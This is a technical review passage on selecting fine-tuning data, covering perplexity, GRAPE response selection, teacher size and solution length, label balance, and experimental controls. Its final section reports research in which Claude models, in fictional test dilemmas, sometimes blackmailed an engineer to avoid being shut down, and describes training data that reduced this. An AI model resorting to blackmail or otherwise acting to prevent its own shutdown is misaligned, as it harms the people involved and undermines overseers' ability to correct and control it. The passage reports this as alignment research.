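In their crossed experiment, Harada and colleagues found that datasets with lower perplexity for a base tended to produce larger gains on many of the bases and tests. The average length of the examples had only a modest relation to the gains. Similarity of content had an even weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.112 when measured by BERTScore, which compares texts using a small language model's internal representations. With 120 pairs of datasets and tests (ten datasets and 12 tests), a correlation would have to exceed about 0.18 to be distinguishable from zero.

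Topic still matters, since the maths datasets in that experiment helped mainly on maths tests. BERTScore is probably too crude to detect this.

The perplexity result also needs caution because three of the ten datasets were parts of FLAN, which lowered most scores and has many very short answers. A base can't easily predict a one-word answer without a sign that one word is wanted, so FLAN's perplexity is probably high, and part of the correlation may come from the harm done by short answers. A dataset could also have low perplexity for every base, in which case the correlation would help to find datasets that are good in general, but not the dataset that suits a particular base.

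### Can a model learn from what it already predicts?

An obvious objection to choosing data with low perplexity is that a model learns less from tokens it already predicts well. When SFT trains on a token that the model gives probability p, the size of the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p. The gradient is therefore 50 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99, and a base model that predicted every token perfectly would learn nothing.

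Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, make a similar point formally. They value an example by how far fine-tuning lowers the loss on it:

δ = loss of the base − loss of the tuned model.

This is different from saying that high perplexity is good, as three invented examples show:

| Example | Perplexity for the base | Loss per token before | Loss per token after | δ per token |
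|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum the base can already do | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A method it half knows | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| A random serial number | 55 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

The base model gains little from training on the sum, which it can already do, or on the serial number, which has no pattern to learn.

Wu and colleagues estimated δ with little compute by tuning Llama 3 8B on a small random sample and comparing its loss with the base model's on the remaining examples. They divided δ by the response's length, multiplied it by the number of skills the example required, and called the result information depth. They then drew 36 datasets of 20,000 examples each from a pool of about 2 million, varying the depth and the range of subjects. Together, the two explained over 70% of the variance in the tuned models' loss on held-out examples. However, those examples came from the same pool,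 so a dataset that covered more of it had an advantage almost by design. The result may not carry over to benchmark scores.

Experiments on factual questions give a more direct answer. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* tuned five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to answer questions without looking anything up. The paper first tested each base model by having it complete every fact many times, using 21 different wordings, and sorted the facts by how often the model succeeded. It then trained the model on each group of facts separately, with one pass through the data.

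The peak at 240 examples mentioned earlier appeared with every group. The study reports that results were up to 14% worse with 1,920 examples, but that figure appears to compare 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones, so some of the drop comes from the choice of facts. When both training sets used unknown facts, Llama 3 8B scored 8.86 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240.

The table shows accuracy after training on 1,920 examples. All the training questions were about places, and the "other topics" did not appear in training.

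| How often the base already completed the training facts correctly | 8B, same topics | 8B, other topics | 70B, same topics | 70B, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 52.9 |
| Up to 25% | 52.7 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 55.4 |
| 25% to 50% | 57.5 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| 50% to 75% | 55.2 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Over 75% | 53.9 | 50.3 | 51.8 | 53.3 |

Partly known facts worked best in all four columns. A base model that usually completes a fact correctly gives the answer a high probability, so the bottom rows correspond roughly to low perplexity. The objection is right about very familiar data, but unknown facts worked even worse.

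Training on unknown facts seems to have made it harder for the model to use what it knew. On the facts the 8B base had known best, accuracy was 83.5% after training on unknown facts and 93.2% after training on well-known ones. The researchers could also undo up to 90% of the weight changes without hurting performance, and doing so sometimes improved it by more than 10%.

The peak at 240 examples applies to recalling facts. Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores on reasoning tasks kept rising up to 10,000 examples, so 240 isn't a general target.

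### Choosing the response that fits the base

A developer can keep the prompts fixed and change only the responses. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces GRAPE, a method that does this. For each prompt, GRAPE collects responses from several models, calculates the probability of each under the base model, and keeps the most probable. The developer then fine-tunes the base model on the selected responses with ordinary SFT. The selection requires no training, only one run of the base model on each response.

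The first experiment used about 80,800 maths, programming and logic problems. Six other models wrote solutions, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. For four base models, training on the solutions chosen by GRAPE gave average scores 2.7 to 13.8 points higher than training on solutions written only by Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of the six according to the researchers. Training on GRAPE's selection also gave better results than training on three times as many solutions.

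The second experiment used existing responses to 350,400 prompts from the training data of two open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Scores are averages over tests of chat, reasoning, knowledge, maths and programming:

| Response used for each prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most probable | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
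| All available data (1.58 million examples) | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

The first three rows have the same prompts and number of examples, so the differences come from the responses. Most of the benefit was in chat, maths and programming. For Llama, the gap between training on the most probable responses and training on the least probable was 9.2 points on MATH but only 1.3 on MMLU, which fits the view that choosing a different response adds few facts.

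GRAPE also helped when every response came from the same teacher. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-72B and trained Mistral 7B on the most probable ones. The resulting model won 33.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.3% for a model trained on an existing set of Qwen2.5-72B's responses.

Training a base model on data chosen to fit it as closely as possible lowered its accuracy. The researchers tuned a base model on another model's maths solutions, had the tuned model write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base on those. Mistral's accuracy on MATH was 18.2% after training on the original solutions and 15.9% after training on the tuned model's solutions. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety. GRAPE avoids this because it chooses among responses that other models wrote, so the response that is most probable under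 the base model can still contain something new.

### When the teacher is much stronger than the student

Many developers take their responses from the strongest model they can afford, which can be a mistake with a small base. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH. One comparison set long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, which include checking and backtracking, against short ones by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other set solutions by a 72B teacher against those by a 3B teacher. The table shows the Qwen students' average scores on five maths tests:

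| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, and larger ones did better with long solutions. The Llama students showed the same reversal between 3B and 8B. This is a crossover interaction, because the solution length that works better changes with student size. The evidence about teacher size is weaker, since the 72B teacher was clearly worse only for the smallest student.

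Li and colleagues suggest that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow a strong teacher. In support, they found that a 1.5B model specialised in maths had a smaller disadvantage than a general model of the same size. All ten students were instruction-tuned, but in a further comparison, small base models had even more trouble than instruction-tuned ones.

The 3B Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 when trained on short solutions alone. But 1.5 points of that 2.5-point gain come from three more correct answers on AMC, a competition test with 40 problems.

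*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiments on the Qwen students and included the students' scores from before training. In most cases, training had made the student worse. The original comparison therefore mostly showed which data did less harm to models that their developer had already tuned.

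The original study had also used only problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the style of the solutions well, but it removes a strong teacher's main advantage, its ability to solve more problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues moved to 15 BBH tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. With this setup, training usually helped. In the comparison of large and small teachers, it helped consistently on 11 tasks, and on eight of those the weaker teacher had some advantage with the smallest students. In the comparison of long and short solutions, such an effect appeared on only two of ten tasks.

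On two tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher produced equal or better students at every size. It had also supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions. With datasets of equal size, most of its advantage disappeared. These results are noisy, because most come from a single run and each task had only about 100 test questions.

The mismatch seems real, but it is not a reason to avoid strong teachers in general. Yang and colleagues' crossed experiment, described earlier, also found that teachers ranked fairly similarly across most base models. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026) still describes small students as learning better from short solutions and not always gaining from the strongest teacher. It also cites experiments with interpolated teachers, in which students typically did best at an intermediate setting. A developer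 with a base of 3 billion parameters or fewer should try short solutions first, and check that training on either short or long solutions beats the untuned model.

### Output length and label balance

Datasets also have properties that their makers may never have thought about. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on one dataset at a time, using 10,000 examples, and tested each model on the other tasks as well. The untuned base scored 9.8% on GSM8K. These are some of the scores after tuning:

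| Training data | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (maths problems with worked solutions) | 45.0 |
| Magicoder (programming) | 19.2 |
| Flipkart (whether a product review is positive) | 14.6 |
| Goat (arithmetic) | 13.4 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 9.3 |

The programming data, Magicoder, helped more than the arithmetic data, Goat. Krishna and colleagues suggest that length explains this, because Goat's answers are short, whereas Magicoder's are closer in length to the worked solutions needed for GSM8K. Models tuned on one kind of writing task tended to answer another kind at a length between the base model's usual length and that of the new data. MNLI was very similar to MetaMath on measures of style and meaning but didn't help, while the Flipkart reviews helped despite being dissimilar. MetaMath itself helped far more than the other datasets, so having the right kind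 of data still matters most.

The proportions of the labels mattered too. After training on the Flipkart reviews, about 81% of which were positive, the model correctly classified 77.2% of film reviews from IMDB. When Krishna and colleagues made half of the training reviews negative, the model classified too many film reviews as negative, and its accuracy on IMDB fell to 57.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They suggest that the model had learned to associate length with negative reviews, since negative reviews on Flipkart are longer than positive ones. Balancing the labels, which is standard advice, may have strengthened this misleading association.

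The paper also reports that balancing raised accuracy in detecting toxic text from 39.1% to 50.1%. Another of its tables gives the first figure as 49.1%, which would make the gain only one point. The study uses only one small base model, so it can't show whether other models would learn the same behaviors.

### Finding out what in the data did the work

A better score after a change of dataset doesn't show which property of the data produced it. The simplest control is to keep the datasets the same size, as in the comparison of probable and random responses. But datasets with the same number of examples can contain different amounts of text. A thousand solutions of 5,000 tokens contain ten times as much text as a thousand of 500. If the longer solutions produce the better score, an experimenter should repeat the comparison with equal numbers of tokens.

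Length needs its own control when the selection rule might favour short or long responses. GRAPE ranks responses by probability, and a response's total probability falls with every token. A response of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each is about 25 times as probable as one of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, although its perplexity is higher (1.43 against 1.11). Ranking by total probability could therefore favour shorter responses as well as those that fit the base model better. Choosing only among responses of similar length would separate the two effects.

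Training on wrong or shuffled answers tests whether the content of the answers matters. Shuffling the answers among the prompts keeps their style, length and label proportions but breaks the link to the questions. If most of the gain remains, it came from those surface properties. Krishna and colleagues trained on a set of Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong labels and got similar scores on other tasks to those from correct labels. On Flipkart, for example, the model scored 16.8% with wrong labels and 15.9% with correct ones. But the untuned base scored 63.6%, so both versions of the training made the model much worse at that task. This control is informative only when training on the correct data helps.

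To show that a dataset suits one base in particular, an experimenter needs a second base. Let d_A be the responses chosen for base A and d_B those chosen for base B. The average benefit of a matching dataset is half the interaction defined earlier:

F = ½ [P(A, d_A) − P(A, d_B) + P(B, d_B) − P(B, d_A)].

Suppose A scores 60 on its own dataset and 57 on B's, while B scores 50 on its own and 49 on A's. Then F is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points. If B had scored 3 points higher on A's dataset than on its own, F would be zero, and d_A would be the better dataset for both bases. Comparing the most probable responses with random ones can't separate these two cases, because responses that are probable under one base may be better for every base.

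Changing the base model can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning data could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on.

The remaining control is a test far from the training data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found it needed one when it tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations (30 million tokens) that they wrote to resemble the test dilemmas, and in which the assistant always behaved well. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour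 only from 22% to 15%.

Better responses helped much more. The researchers had the model write its answers under extra instructions to think about ethics, then removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. The model trained on cases like the test had learned to behave well in one kind of story, but it showed no such improvement on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour.

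In a different dataset, which contained no such stories, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Its 3 million tokens lowered the rate on the original test as much as the 85 million tokens had, and the resulting model did better on the audits. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of conversations doesn't explain the differences on the original test.

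They also removed individual steps from the process that produced the advice data. Without the step in which Claude improved the users' questions, misbehaviour was 2%, close to the full dataset's result. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote the answers to follow Anthropic's written principles, it was 19%. Nearly all of the dataset's value therefore depended on that rewriting. But the original test alone could not have shown that this dataset was better than 85 million tokens of near copies of the test.
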